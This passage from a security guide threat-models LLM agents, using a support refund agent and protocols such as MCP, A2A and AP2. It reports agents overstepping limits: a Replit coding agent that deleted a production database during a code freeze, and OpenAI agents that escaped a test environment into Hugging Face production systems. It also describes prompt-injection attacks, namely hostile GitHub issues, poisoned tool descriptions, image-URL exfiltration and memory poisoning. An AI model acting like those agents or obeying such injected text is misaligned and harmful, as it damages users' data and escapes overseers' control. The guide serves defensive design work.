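The harness should limit the turns and spending for each email, and pass unfinished cases to an employee. The company might also set a single daily budget for the whole agent, but an attacker could use it up and stop the service for everyone. Limits per sender reduce this risk, though an attacker with many addresses can get around them.

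### Elevation of privilege

In the refund example, the customer's rights never change, so a review of user accounts would find nothing wrong. The refund agent is a confused deputy, meaning that someone without its legitimate authority induces it to use that authority on their behalf.

The fix has to restrict what the refund agent can do for a particular customer. Ordinary code could check that the order belongs to the sender, that the company hasn't already refunded it and that the amount doesn't exceed the purchase price. The 50-euro limit caps the size of each automatic payment but not the number of payments.

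### The 57 threats to the Model Context Protocol

Huang and colleagues applied STRIDE to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in March 2026 and listed 57 threats across five components: the host with its client, the model, the tool server, external data stores and the authorisation server, which issues access tokens. The table shows the categories they chose alongside those of the support agent's original 97 questions.

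| Category | Threats listed by Huang and colleagues | Questions for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 6 (11%) | 8 (8%) |
| Tampering | 22 (39%) | 25 (26%) |
| Repudiation | 1 (2%) | 9 (9%) |
| Information disclosure | 16 (28%) | 25 (26%) |
| Denial of service | 7 (12%) | 25 (26%) |
| Elevation of privilege | 5 (9%) | 5 (5%) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the threats involve tampering or information disclosure. That is true of their list, but it probably reflects their sources more than the protocol. They took threats from earlier publications and assigned each one a STRIDE category, so a threat missing from those publications had little chance of entering their list. For example, ten of the 13 threats to the model are the entries of a top-ten list from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security.

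Their only repudiation threat is weak or missing logs on the tool server. But a user could also approve a tool call in the host and later deny doing so, and someone could dispute who requested a token from the authorisation server. A per-element analysis would have raised both possibilities because it applies all six categories to every process.

The category totals also depend on how they divided the threats and which single label they gave each one. They list insecure communication at the client and vulnerable communication at the server as separate threats, although both descriptions cover intercepted or altered data. They label both as tampering, even though interception is information disclosure.

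The comparison with the 97 questions is also limited because a question may lead to no threats or to several, and the support agent is only one design. The percentages show where a team would look, not where it would find the most problems. Even so, the study gives no good reason to spend less time on repudiation.

### MCP-38

Shen and colleagues developed the *MCP-38* catalogue in four phases. In the first, they divided the protocol into four surfaces: user interaction, client, protocol messages and server. For each surface, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust, and what would follow. In the second, they compared the candidate threats with existing security lists and research. They merged threats that had the same root cause and attack surface, and split those that needed different fixes.

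The third phase kept only the candidates with documented evidence that someone had carried them out, either in a laboratory or against a real system. The last phase grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of countermeasure they need. For instance, direct prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions are in different groups because Shen and colleagues propose isolating untrusted context for the first and checking tool definitions for the second.

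The first phase resembles a per-element analysis and avoids some of the problems of sorting old lists. The third phase suits a catalogue of demonstrated attacks but not a review of a new design, which nobody has attacked yet. The third phase may also remove too many repudiation threats, since attacks that leave no record are hard to document, though the catalogue does include the protocol's lack of a built-in audit trail.

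Neither catalogue has a separate entry for poisoning an agent's long-term memory, partly because the memory belongs to the host application and not to the protocol. A team that used only these catalogues could therefore miss the tampering threat in the support agent's table, which it would find by checking every data store.

### When the label matters

Shen and colleagues give more than a third of their categories two or three STRIDE labels. This avoids forcing a choice between labels, but it makes the totals for each label less meaningful. The two catalogues also label some similar threats differently.

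| Threat | Huang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Elevation of privilege | Tampering and elevation of privilege |
| Imitation of a tool's name | Tampering in one entry, spoofing in another | Spoofing and elevation of privilege |
| Over-reliance on the model | Tampering | Elevation of privilege |

Hernan and colleagues consider an attacker who deletes a salesperson from a list. This could count as tampering or as denial of service, and they choose tampering. That is sensible when both labels lead to the same fix. Whichever label the team uses for a confused deputy, the program has to check whether the person behind each request has the right to make it. The extra tampering label does no harm unless someone concludes that protecting the request from alteration is enough. It isn't enough, because the support agent's refund request could arrive exactly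 as the harness sent it and still serve the wrong person.

When one tool imitates another's name, the STRIDE category a team chooses can lead it to the wrong fix. A team that treats the imitation as tampering may check the tool's hash, but the impostor's tool would pass because it hasn't changed since the impostor published it. Treating the imitation as spoofing leads the team to check who published the tool and whether another server already uses its name. Elevation of privilege raises the separate question of what the impostor could do if the model called its tool.

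The catalogues use similar names for different over-reliance threats. Huang and colleagues mean blind trust in a model's output, as when the employee approves a refund because the model's reason sounds convincing. Shen and colleagues mean leaving security decisions to the model, as when the 50-euro limit exists only in the model's instructions. The employee needs independent evidence, such as the order record, and the limit needs to be enforced in code. The team should record these as two threats, because fixing one would leave the other in place.

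## Analysing tool permissions and combinations of tools

STRIDE-per-element covers one part of the system at a time, so it can miss harm that requires several tools. For example, an agent with one tool that reads files and another that sends email can leak a file, though neither tool could do so alone. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) calls this capability chaining. The team therefore needs to work out what the agent can do with all its tools in one session, meaning the series of steps that share a context.

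Such combinations are becoming easier to assemble. Acharya and Gupta cite a count of 177,436 Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. In that count, the share of tools that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

### The GitHub case of 2025

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, some public and some private. Its official tool server lets an agent read repositories and the issues (bug reports and requests) that people file, and propose changes through pull requests. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security tools for agents, describes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) how these abilities can combine to leak data.

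The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so they filed one containing instructions for an agent. The account's owner then asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues. The agent read that issue and copied material from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read about the owner's private projects, salary and plans to move to South America.

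The owner had the right to do each of these things. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that the attack used no bug in the server, which could reach the private data because it used the user's account. Invariant Labs conclude that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. Shen and colleagues seem to describe the same case, but they present it as an attack on developers through malicious files, while Invariant Labs describe a demonstration on their own repositories.

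In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a blog post about the case, Simon Willison calls the combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak. But a customer seeking an undeserved refund doesn't need private data, so the team also has to look for irreversible actions.

### What makes an agent a confused deputy

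The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* recounts that engineers allowed a compiler to write to its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

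Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using. A program is a confused deputy when it has authority that the requester lacks, the requester can influence what the program acts on, and the system checks only the program's authority.

The support agent meets this definition whenever it looks up an order. The harness can read every order, an email can influence which order number the model puts in the call, and the database checks only the harness's account. An agent is also easier to confuse than a compiler, because anyone whose text reaches the context can act as a requester. In the GitHub case, the owner and the issue's author made different requests.

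Hardy stresses that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. The same can happen to an agent that only reads and sorts mail. A hostile email might make it file a message in the wrong folder, but once someone adds a refund tool, the same email can cost money.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower attack, in which a tool server connects many clients to an outside service under a single identity. The user approves that identity once, and a browser cookie records the approval. An attacker then registers a new client and sends the user a link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, which gives the attacker access to the user's account. Servers can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client, but that would not affect the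 support agent's lookups.

### Whose authority a call runs under

For every tool, the team should find out which account its calls use. The account determines how much a hostile instruction can reach and who will appear in the records afterwards.

| Authority | Example | What a hostile instruction can reach | Whom the receiving system's log names |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | The GitHub server, working on a developer's account | Everything the user has granted the server | The user, even for calls the user never wanted |
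| The agent's own | A database account that only the harness uses | Everything the agent needs for any customer | The agent, but not the customer it was serving |
| A shared service account | One account for the support agent and the company's reporting software | Everything that either program needs | The account, but not the program |

A shared account is usually the worst choice for an agent. The security vendor Noma Security says the common failure is a permanent service account with broad access, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*. Noma recommends delegated credentials, which let a program act for one user and then expire. It suggests asking whether the agent's identity is shared or per-user, whether its credentials cover only the task, and whether they expire.

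Delegation does not always restrict an agent enough, though. The agent in the GitHub case was already acting for one user, whose authority covered both the public and the private repositories. The support agent's customers have no accounts in the company's database and therefore no credentials to delegate, so the harness has to create the restriction itself.

### Token passthrough and broad scopes

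Programs often prove their authority with an access token, a piece of data that they attach to each request. The token's scopes define what the holder may do, such as read files or change records.

Token passthrough happens when a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. The other service may then record the wrong caller, and limits that the tool server should enforce may not apply. Someone with a stolen token could also use the server as a relay. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the practice. A server must reject any token not issued for it and needs a separate token for each service it calls.

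Suppose the support agent used a single company token for both the mail server and the customer database. The mail server's maker would then receive a token that also gives access to the database. With separate tokens, the maker would get access only to the mail.

The ban was hard to follow at first. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025), a developer's critique, objects that the June 2025 specification offered no standard way for a tool server to authenticate to the services behind it, so even official servers couldn't comply. The July 2026 text explains that the server can act as a client of the other service and get a token from that service's own authorisation server. Older servers may not work this way, so a team should ask each server's maker.

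Broad scopes make a stolen token more damaging. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server advertises every scope it has, the client requests them all, and a thief who finds the token in a log gains access to files, databases and administrative functions. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes and requesting others when the agent first needs them.

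Two details of that guidance weaken it for agents. If the server doesn't specify which scope it needs, the client requests all scopes. When a client requests a new scope, it is also supposed to request the ones it had before, so permissions tend to accumulate. An agent that needed refund permission for one email could still have it while reading the next. The harness should therefore discard the token after each task.

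Even a narrow token for the right server only establishes what the program may do. The support agent's token could correctly allow "read orders" and still let the agent fetch another customer's order.

### The permission table

The analysis of tool combinations has six steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call, with the account each call uses.
2. Mark whether each tool brings in untrusted text, reads private data, sends data outside or does something irreversible.
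3. Search the data-flow diagram for paths that combine these abilities.
4. Estimate the worst loss each path could cause.
5. Remove or restrict a step in each serious path, then search again.
6. Repeat the analysis when someone adds a tool, a permission or a source of text.

The table shows the second step for the tools that the support agent's main model can call.

| Tool | Brings in untrusted text | Reads private data | Sends data outside | Does something irreversible |
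|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes, customers' emails | Yes, its arguments go to the mail server's maker | No |
| Query customers | Yes, delivery notes | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail | Yes, error messages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Save a note | No | No | No | No |
| Read notes | Yes | Yes, if they mention customers | No | No |
| Request a refund | Only if the decision includes free text | No | No | Yes |

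An agent that can read mail, query customer records and send mail has the combination of tools needed to leak data. Being able to read mail and request refunds is enough for it to take an irreversible action.

The third column is the easiest to get wrong, because a tool can send data out without having "send" in its name. Huang and colleagues tested a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Its description included instructions for the model to read files containing credentials and copy their contents into an extra argument, so calling the tool sent the credentials to the server.

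An agent can leak data without a tool for sending it. In ForcedLeak, which Noma analysed, hostile instructions entered a Salesforce customer record through a web form. When an employee asked the company's agent to process the record, the agent looked up sensitive data and put it in the web address of an image. Requesting the image then sent the data to an outside domain that Salesforce's security settings still allowed. The support agent's team should therefore check whether the employee's approval screen loads images from the text it displays.

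Noma looked at hundreds of popular tool servers and skills, and its figures suggest that risky combinations are common. Half of the servers that can communicate externally also take in untrusted text and read sensitive data, so a single server can have every capability required to leak data. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026) gives more of Noma's figures: 76% of servers in organisations have high-risk capabilities, 60% can change state or data, and one in four popular servers can run arbitrary code. Noma is a vendor and used its own categories. Its figures measure what tools could do, including much of what makes them useful, rather than how often attacks succeed.

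Noma describes five dangerous combinations. Three cover leaks of sensitive data, hostile instructions in trusted records, and untrusted text that reaches a tool able to run code. The other two cover destructive changes and small fraudulent payments that an insider schedules by altering the agent's memory. As an example of destruction without an attacker, Help Net Security cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database during a code freeze. The fourth column is worth filling in even for an agent that reads only trusted text.

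The table also saves work when there are many tools. According to Noma, a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, and even a hundred tools form 161,700 sets of three. Instead of inspecting every set, the team can check whether the first three columns each contain a "yes" for the same agent. If they do, the team should assume that a leak is possible until it finds something that prevents it.

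### Searching the diagram for paths

The table doesn't show the route an attack would take or where a check could stop it. For that, the team can treat the data-flow diagram as a directed graph, with the elements as points and the flows as arrows. Let R(a, b) mean that the arrows lead from a to b. If u is a source of untrusted text, m the model, p a store of private data and o an outlet, a leak is possible when

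R(u, m) and R(p, m) and R(m, o).

If i is an irreversible act, untrusted text may be able to cause it when

R(u, m) and R(m, i).

In the support agent, a leak could follow flows 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 5, 6, 4 and 2. A hostile email reaches the model, which requests a stranger's order and puts the returned record in a reply to the attacker. This route passes through the model twice, so a standard search for paths that never revisit a point would miss it. Checking each part of the condition separately avoids this problem. The route to an undeserved refund follows the seven-flow path from the email to the payment provider and passes through the model only once.

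Memory poisoning spans two conversations. Flows 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9 store the hostile note during the first, and flows 10 and 5 bring it into another customer's context during the second. As long as all customers share one memory, the team should analyse all their conversations as a single session.

An arrow in the graph shows only that data can move, so a path is just a possible attack. The team should check what data each arrow can carry and whether ordinary code restricts that data. Flow 13, for instance, can carry a wrong amount but not a hostile sentence. Where an agent sends requests to a second agent, such as the refund agent, the team should also analyse what the second agent is permitted to do.

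Acharya and Gupta propose a more formal version that models each tool call as a change in the system's state, so that software could check properties such as whether data stays within its permitted area. They estimate that their full defence would cover 91% of the threats they list, but call this figure theoretical. A formal check would also miss any route out for data that nobody had included in the model.

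### What a path could cost

Putting a price on a path helps the team decide how much effort to spend on it. Suppose every one of the support agent's 500 daily emails produced one undeserved refund at the automatic limit. The daily loss would be

500 × 50 euros = 25,000 euros,

without anyone approving anything. If employees approved larger refunds by habit, the loss could reach

500 × 200 euros = 100,000 euros.

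These figures assume that no code checks whether the customer has a valid claim and that the number of emails stays at 500. An attacker could send more emails or get several refunds from one, so without a daily limit, refunds could total more than 100,000 euros.

A limit of 1,000 euros a day caps both losses at that amount, as long as it counts automatic and approved refunds together. If the attack went unnoticed for a week, the company would lose at most 7,000 euros, compared with 175,000 euros in automatic refunds alone without the limit. But an attacker could use up the limit with 20 refunds of 50 euros, and honest customers would have to wait. Employees could review the waiting refunds, but they shouldn't be able to raise the limit with a single click.

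The refund tool's code should enforce this limit. Flow 14 is the only arrow to the payment provider, so a check there covers every path to the provider in the diagram. The check wouldn't stop someone who stole the refund tool's key and contacted the provider directly. If the provider can also enforce a daily limit, the company should use that limit as well.

### Narrower permissions and separate sessions

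The daily limit does not reduce the risk of leaks. The simplest way to reduce it is to replace a broad tool with a narrower one, such as a lookup limited to the verified sender's orders. The agent then cannot use the tool to retrieve and leak other people's orders.

A per-task credential enforces the restriction outside the model. Once the harness has identified the customer, it can obtain a credential that covers only that customer's orders and expires within minutes. The database will then reject any request the model makes for another customer's order.

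This resembles Hardy's solution, the capability, which is a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. The user had no capability for the billing file, so could not have passed one to the compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, argues for using capabilities with agents.

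Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. Hardy reports that this approach added complexity and that some applications soon needed more than two authorities. It would be worse for an agent, because a hostile email could influence the model's choice.

A holder may pass a capability to another program, as the user would have done with the compiler, but nobody should be able to forge one. A credential in a model's context is ordinary text that may leak into a reply, and anyone who reads it there could use it. The harness should therefore hold the credential and never show it to the model.

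Separate sessions keep untrusted text and private data out of the same context. After the GitHub demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed a rule, which its own product enforces, that an agent may use only one repository per session. Ordinary code checks the repository named in each call and blocks any call that names a different one from earlier calls. This would have stopped the demonstrated leak, but it would also block a developer who needs two repositories in one session. The published rule covers only repository tools, so an agent that also had email might still send the data out by email.

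For the support agent, a separate session means a new context and a separate memory for each customer. Neither prevents the refund fraud, because the attacker's email and the refund request are part of the same conversation. Designs that keep untrusted text from influencing actions can prevent more attacks, but they limit what the agent can do.

### How well human approval works

One remaining defence is to ask a person to confirm each risky call. This was available in the GitHub case, since Claude Desktop asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

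Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

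Hyrax, a vendor's blog, reports a more telling test, in which Anthropic's human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic ran the test on its own product and had just made the classifier the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. Reviewing commands also differs from reviewing refunds, but if employees caught the same 13.6% of the support agent's undeserved 200-euro refunds, the company would still lose 86,400 of the 100,000 euros.

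People are unlikely to review requests carefully when there are too many of them. An employee who had to approve 500 refunds in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. This is weak evidence, because people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security. Still, it makes sense to ask employees for a few well-informed decisions a day and let code handle the rest.

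Even an attentive user can judge only what the screen shows. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues rated how well seven clients displayed a tool call's arguments, and scored one high, four partial and two low. The top-rated client, the coding assistant Cline, still required sideways scrolling to show long values, according to the paper's introduction. An attacker can put stolen data beyond the visible edge, so that the user sees only what looks like a harmless request to add two numbers.

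The support agent's approval screen should show the order number, amount, purchase price, earlier refunds and recipient in full. Every value except the requested amount should come from the company's records. The code should then pay exactly the amount shown to the recipient shown. If the model could change either after the employee clicked "yes", the company could make a payment the employee hadn't approved.

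## Analysing messages and delegation between agents

The support agent's main model cannot pay a refund itself, but it can ask the refund agent to pay one. A list of the harness's own credentials would therefore understate what a hostile email can achieve. Let P(a) be the set of actions that agent a can perform with its own credentials. If agents b₁ to bₙ accept its requests, the actions it can bring about are at most

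E(a) = P(a) ∪ E(b₁) ∪ … ∪ E(bₙ).

Each agent that joins a delegation chain can add to the authority available through it. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a compromised agent can reach another agent's tools by delegating a task to it. The receiving agent can limit what it does for each requester only if it knows on whose behalf the request is made.

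An agent that receives a request from another agent cannot reliably tell whether an instruction in it came from the sender's user or from an attacker who planted it in the sender's context. Ordinary programs usually send each other fixed fields, such as an order number and an amount, but a request between agents is often a paragraph of free text that mixes the customer's words, the company's rules and the model's own conclusions.

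For every request between agents, the team should ask:

- Who sent the message?
- Was the sender allowed to ask for this?
- Did the request originate with the user?

A key or token can identify the agent that sent a message, and a permission rule can limit what that agent may ask for, but neither shows where the request originated. Evidence of its origin must be recorded before the sender's model runs, because anything in the model's context may influence its output.

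### How A2A passes on a task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which one agent finds another and gives it work. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide for developers, explains that the version 1.0 specification has been fixed since March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the project.

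Suppose the company connects the harness and the refund agent through A2A. A refund request then takes five steps:

1. The refund agent publishes an agent card, a file with its name, a description, its skills and the address for requests.
2. The harness finds the card, either at a standard path on the refund agent's web domain or in a catalogue.
3. The harness sends a message with its access token. The refund agent opens a task with an identifier and a state, such as "submitted" or "working".
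4. If the refund agent needs an approval or a credential, it changes the state to "authorisation required" and waits.
5. The refund agent marks the task as completed and returns the result.

An agent's card deserves the same suspicion as a tool description, because its text may enter the model's context. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and in the other, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or example prompts.

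A signature lets the harness detect changes made to a card after signing. It doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy or remove hostile instructions the signer wrote. Signing is also optional. According to *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, publishers and clients each have to switch it on. Without the signature check, someone who replaces the card could redirect refund requests or remove the login requirement.

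*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) distinguishes what A2A specifies from what it leaves to developers. It is a blog post from AGNTCY, a project with its own identity system for agents.

| Matter | What A2A specifies | What developers must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tasks | Every operation requires an authorisation check | The rules for that check |
| The requested action | The card can list skills and the permissions each one needs | How to identify the action, since no standard field in the request names it |
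| Approval during a task | An agent can pause, and the request can travel up the chain to a person | What the approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it |
| Credentials | The card states which kinds of login the agent accepts | Whether to tie a credential to one task |

Permission rules are hard to enforce because the message has no field for the requested action. A rule such as "the harness may request refunds but not change bank details" applies to a named action, but the receiving agent has to infer the action from prose. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the action. The declaration should only narrow what the sender may already do, because otherwise an attacker could gain a permission by claiming it.

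The protocol also follows a principle of "opaque execution", which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* explains as cooperation without sharing internal thoughts, plans or tools. This suits companies that want to keep their systems private, but it means the refund agent receives only the request, not the email that prompted it, unless the harness sends both.

### How A2A compares with three other protocols

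*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Agents using Agora negotiate how they will communicate, partly in natural language. ANP gives each agent an identifier that others can verify cryptographically.

The researchers sorted published threats into three groups: authentication and access control, the integrity of the supply chain, and reliable operation. They then assessed 12 vulnerabilities, four each for setting up, running and updating a system. Following a risk guide from NIST, the US standards agency, they rated likelihood L and impact I from 1 to 3 for each protocol and multiplied them:

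R = L × I.

A result of 1 or 2 is low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. MCP and Agora generally scored worst, A2A was in the middle, and ANP scored best, though it also had weaknesses, such as unverified software dependencies. Concerns about A2A include tokens that grant too much access and last too long, which matters when one agent delegates to another.

The ratings are expert judgements about designs, made without incident data, and they go out of date quickly. For instance, the study treats A2A's agent cards as unsigned, although Ghumare notes that the format has included a signature field since version 0.3, released in July 2025. The concern still applies wherever nobody checks the signature.

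Anbiaee and colleagues tested a weakness of MCP by connecting a client to a legitimate payment server and an attacker's server that both offered a tool with the same name. They ran 100 trials for each condition. When the client chose the first server on its list, it called the attacker's tool in every trial if the attacker's server was listed first, and in none otherwise. When it chose the best-matching description, it again called the attacker's tool in all or none of the trials, depending on which server had the more convincing text. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it called the attacker's tool in 52 trials.

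These results follow almost directly from the selection rules, so they don't indicate how often real agents choose wrongly. They do show that a tool's name cannot identify its provider. The same caution about names applies to finding agents through A2A, which has no standard registry and, according to Ghumare, describes skills only by names, tags and examples.

### From the harness to the refund agent

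STRIDE-per-interaction, which examines one exchange at a time, suits flow 11, the refund request. The team considers the harness, the refund agent and the message together.

| Category | What could go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Another program sends a request as the harness, or an impostor's agent card diverts the harness's requests | Both sides prove their identity, and the harness accepts only the refund agent's known card |
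| Tampering | Someone changes the order number or amount on the way | The connection protects messages against alteration |
| Repudiation | The harness's log shows a request for 20 euros, but the refund agent paid 50 | The refund agent logs the request as received, with a task number that both logs share |
| Information disclosure | The free-text reason includes another customer's address | Code removes everything the refund agent doesn't need |
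| Denial of service | One email produces hundreds of requests, which fill the employee's approval queue | Code limits the requests per email |
| Elevation of privilege | A customer with no claim makes the refund agent her confused deputy | Code checks the customer's entitlement, not only the harness's permission |

### How an email becomes a refund instruction

Suppose a customer's parcel arrived undamaged. She writes that it was broken, and adds a sentence worded like an internal note, according to which the company has confirmed the damage and owes her 50 euros. The attack then proceeds as follows:

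1. The harness receives the email and puts it into the context (flows 1, 3 and 5).
2. The model produces a request for a 50-euro refund, giving "damage confirmed" as the reason (flow 6).
3. The harness sends the request with a valid token (flow 11).
4. The refund agent verifies that the harness sent the message and that the harness may request refunds.
5. The amount is within the automatic limit, so the refund agent has the money paid (flows 13 and 14).

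Both agents authenticated correctly, and nobody altered the message between them. The failure occurred at the second step, when a customer's claim was relayed as a statement by the company's own software. A longer key or a shorter-lived token would not have prevented this. The refund agent must treat the reason as text from the customer, regardless of the sender, and get the facts that decide the refund from another source.

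### Adding a signed record of the original request

The company could also preserve evidence of what the customer sent. When an email arrives, ordinary code creates a record containing the sender's verified address, a hash of the email, the time and a task number. Before the model reads the email, the code signs the record with a key that never enters the model's context. The harness attaches the record to any refund request. The refund agent's code checks the signature, confirms that the order belongs to that sender, and refuses a second refund for the same task.

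| Attack or error | Does the signed record stop it? |
|---|---|
| A program without the signing key invents a refund request | Yes, it has no valid record |
| The harness sends the same request twice | Yes, the task number has already been used |
| A hostile note in memory leads the model to refund a stranger's order | Yes, the order doesn't belong to the sender |
| The same note leads the model to refund a customer who only asked about delivery | No, unless the record also states what she asked for |
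| The customer lies about the damage, or includes instructions to the model | No, the record preserves her email exactly as she wrote it |
| The mail server invents an email | No, the code signs whatever it receives |

A web form would make the record more useful. If the customer selects an order and chooses "refund" from a list, code can compare the refund agent's action with her choice, which it could not do reliably with a paragraph of prose. Similarly, AGNTCY says that in longer chains a person can use the original objective to judge an approval, but a service further down the chain cannot check a call against that objective.

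The record can also stop authority from growing along the chain, if each agent applies the strictest limit so far. Suppose the customer paid 30 euros for the order, the harness may request up to 200 euros, and the refund agent may pay up to 50 automatically. The automatic refund should then be at most

min(30, 200, 50) = 30 euros.

Without the customer's own limit, the refund agent could pay 50 euros.

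AGNTCY has sketched a token that would carry such limits between organisations, but doesn't issue it yet. The token would list the user, each agent acting for her, the task, the permitted action and the expiry time. A draft published through the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, instead describes how existing standards could cover agents' identity and authorisation, and where gaps remain.

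### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records for agents that shop on a user's behalf. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) analyses version 0.2, released in April 2026, which also covers purchases made while the user is away.

The protocol uses two kinds of signed record, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a payment mandate shows the payment services that she authorised the payment. Both contain a hash of the same merchant-signed checkout, so a payment mandate for one basket fails verification if it is used for another. A user who will be away first approves open mandates with limits, such as a maximum price. Her agent later signs closed mandates for a specific purchase, and the merchant and payment services check them against her limits.

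A valid mandate proves that an authorised key signed its exact terms, but not that those terms match what the user wanted, because the shopping agent drafted them after reading product pages, tool results and messages from other agents.

Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats in five families: manipulated meaning (10), false authority (9), compromised suppliers and sources of trust (13), mismatched transaction records (9) and missing accountability (7). They rate eight as high-risk in at least one way of deploying the protocol, and their five demonstrations cover all eight.

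| Demonstration | How it works | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated limit | A user wants a camera for at most 50 dollars. The merchant's catalogue and quote tool justify a limit of 80, and an agent with weakened instructions raises no warning. The user approves the higher limit. | Code compares the limit with the user's request, and the approval screen shows the exact maximum |
| Confused roles | A competitor's tool with a similar name receives quote requests and learns live transaction numbers. The competitor uses them to call tools reserved for the service that issues payment credentials. | Tie each tool to one server, and sign the caller's identity and role in every call |
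| Stolen credentials | A merchant looks up a rival's transaction in a shared store, which returns the payment token without checking who owns it | Record the merchant with each token and check it at every lookup |
| Downgrade | A look-alike address leads the shopping agent to use version 0.1, which lacks some defences against reused mandates | Require an exact match and stop if it fails |
| False risk data | A fraudster's own agent reports a low risk score and a completed identity check in an unsigned field | Accept risk data only if an authorised source has signed it |

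The inflated limit is closest to the support agent's problem. The merchant had shaped the explanation the user relied on, although she saw the higher limit and nobody forged a signature. The attack needs several things to go wrong together, including a bad change to an agent's instructions.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so Aviv and colleagues built their own system to attack. Their demonstrations prove that certain design choices are dangerous, but don't establish that real payment services have made them. The researchers also ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to generate STRIDE threats, once for each of five deployment designs. It at least partly identified 32 of their 48 threats. The 16 it missed included four of the ten threats involving manipulated meaning.

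### Errors and injections that spread

When one agent's output becomes another's input, mistakes can pass between agents as easily as attacks. If the support agent's model misreads 15 euros as 50, the refund agent receives only the wrong figure. A second agent catches such errors only if it checks an independent source, in this case the order record.

Spread depends on how many agents receive each message as well as on how easily each one is misled. Suppose every affected agent writes to k others, and each of those passes the hostile text on with probability p. Ignoring overlaps, the expected number of agents passing it on after n steps is

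(kp)ⁿ.

Suppose one misled agent messages three others, each message has a 0.5 probability of misleading its recipient, and every newly misled agent does the same. The expected number of newly misled agents then grows to about 7.6 at the fifth step. With one recipient per agent, it falls to about 0.03, so removing unnecessary connections can limit the spread even if the models stay equally easy to mislead.

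The support agent can write to only one agent, but its shared memory has a similar effect. A single hostile note could enter 500 conversations a day. If it led to an unwarranted 50-euro refund in just 1% of them, the company would lose 250 euros a day from one email.

An agent can also take a harmful action without an attacker or a misreading. AGNTCY describes a security evaluation in which OpenAI's agents, told to solve a benchmark, escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for anything that would help them finish. AGNTCY argues that such routes stay open when permissions are tied to an agent rather than to its current task.

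Detecting threats that spread between agents is difficult. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner for AP2 systems and planted five threats in a design with several agents on each side. The scanner found three of the threats in every run. It missed the poisoned context and a chain of actions that were each acceptable but together exceeded what the user wanted.

An agent that receives a task through A2A and carries it out through MCP has to reconcile the two protocols' different rules about identity and permission. Acharya and Gupta compared three MCP security benchmarks and found that none covered attacks on this mismatch.

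Two agents can also influence each other without using either protocol, through any place where one can write and the other can read, such as a shared folder or a ticket system. The team should draw those flows even if nobody intended the agents to use them.

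## Threats that STRIDE misses and the methods that extend it

Asking about each part separately gave the support agent's team a useful list of threats. But the team had to search for paths to see how an email reaches the payment provider, and look more closely at the refund request to see why valid tokens don't stop it. Some critics argue that STRIDE is the wrong tool for agents because it assumes parts with fixed roles, examines those parts one at a time, and assumes an attacker.

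### The case against STRIDE alone

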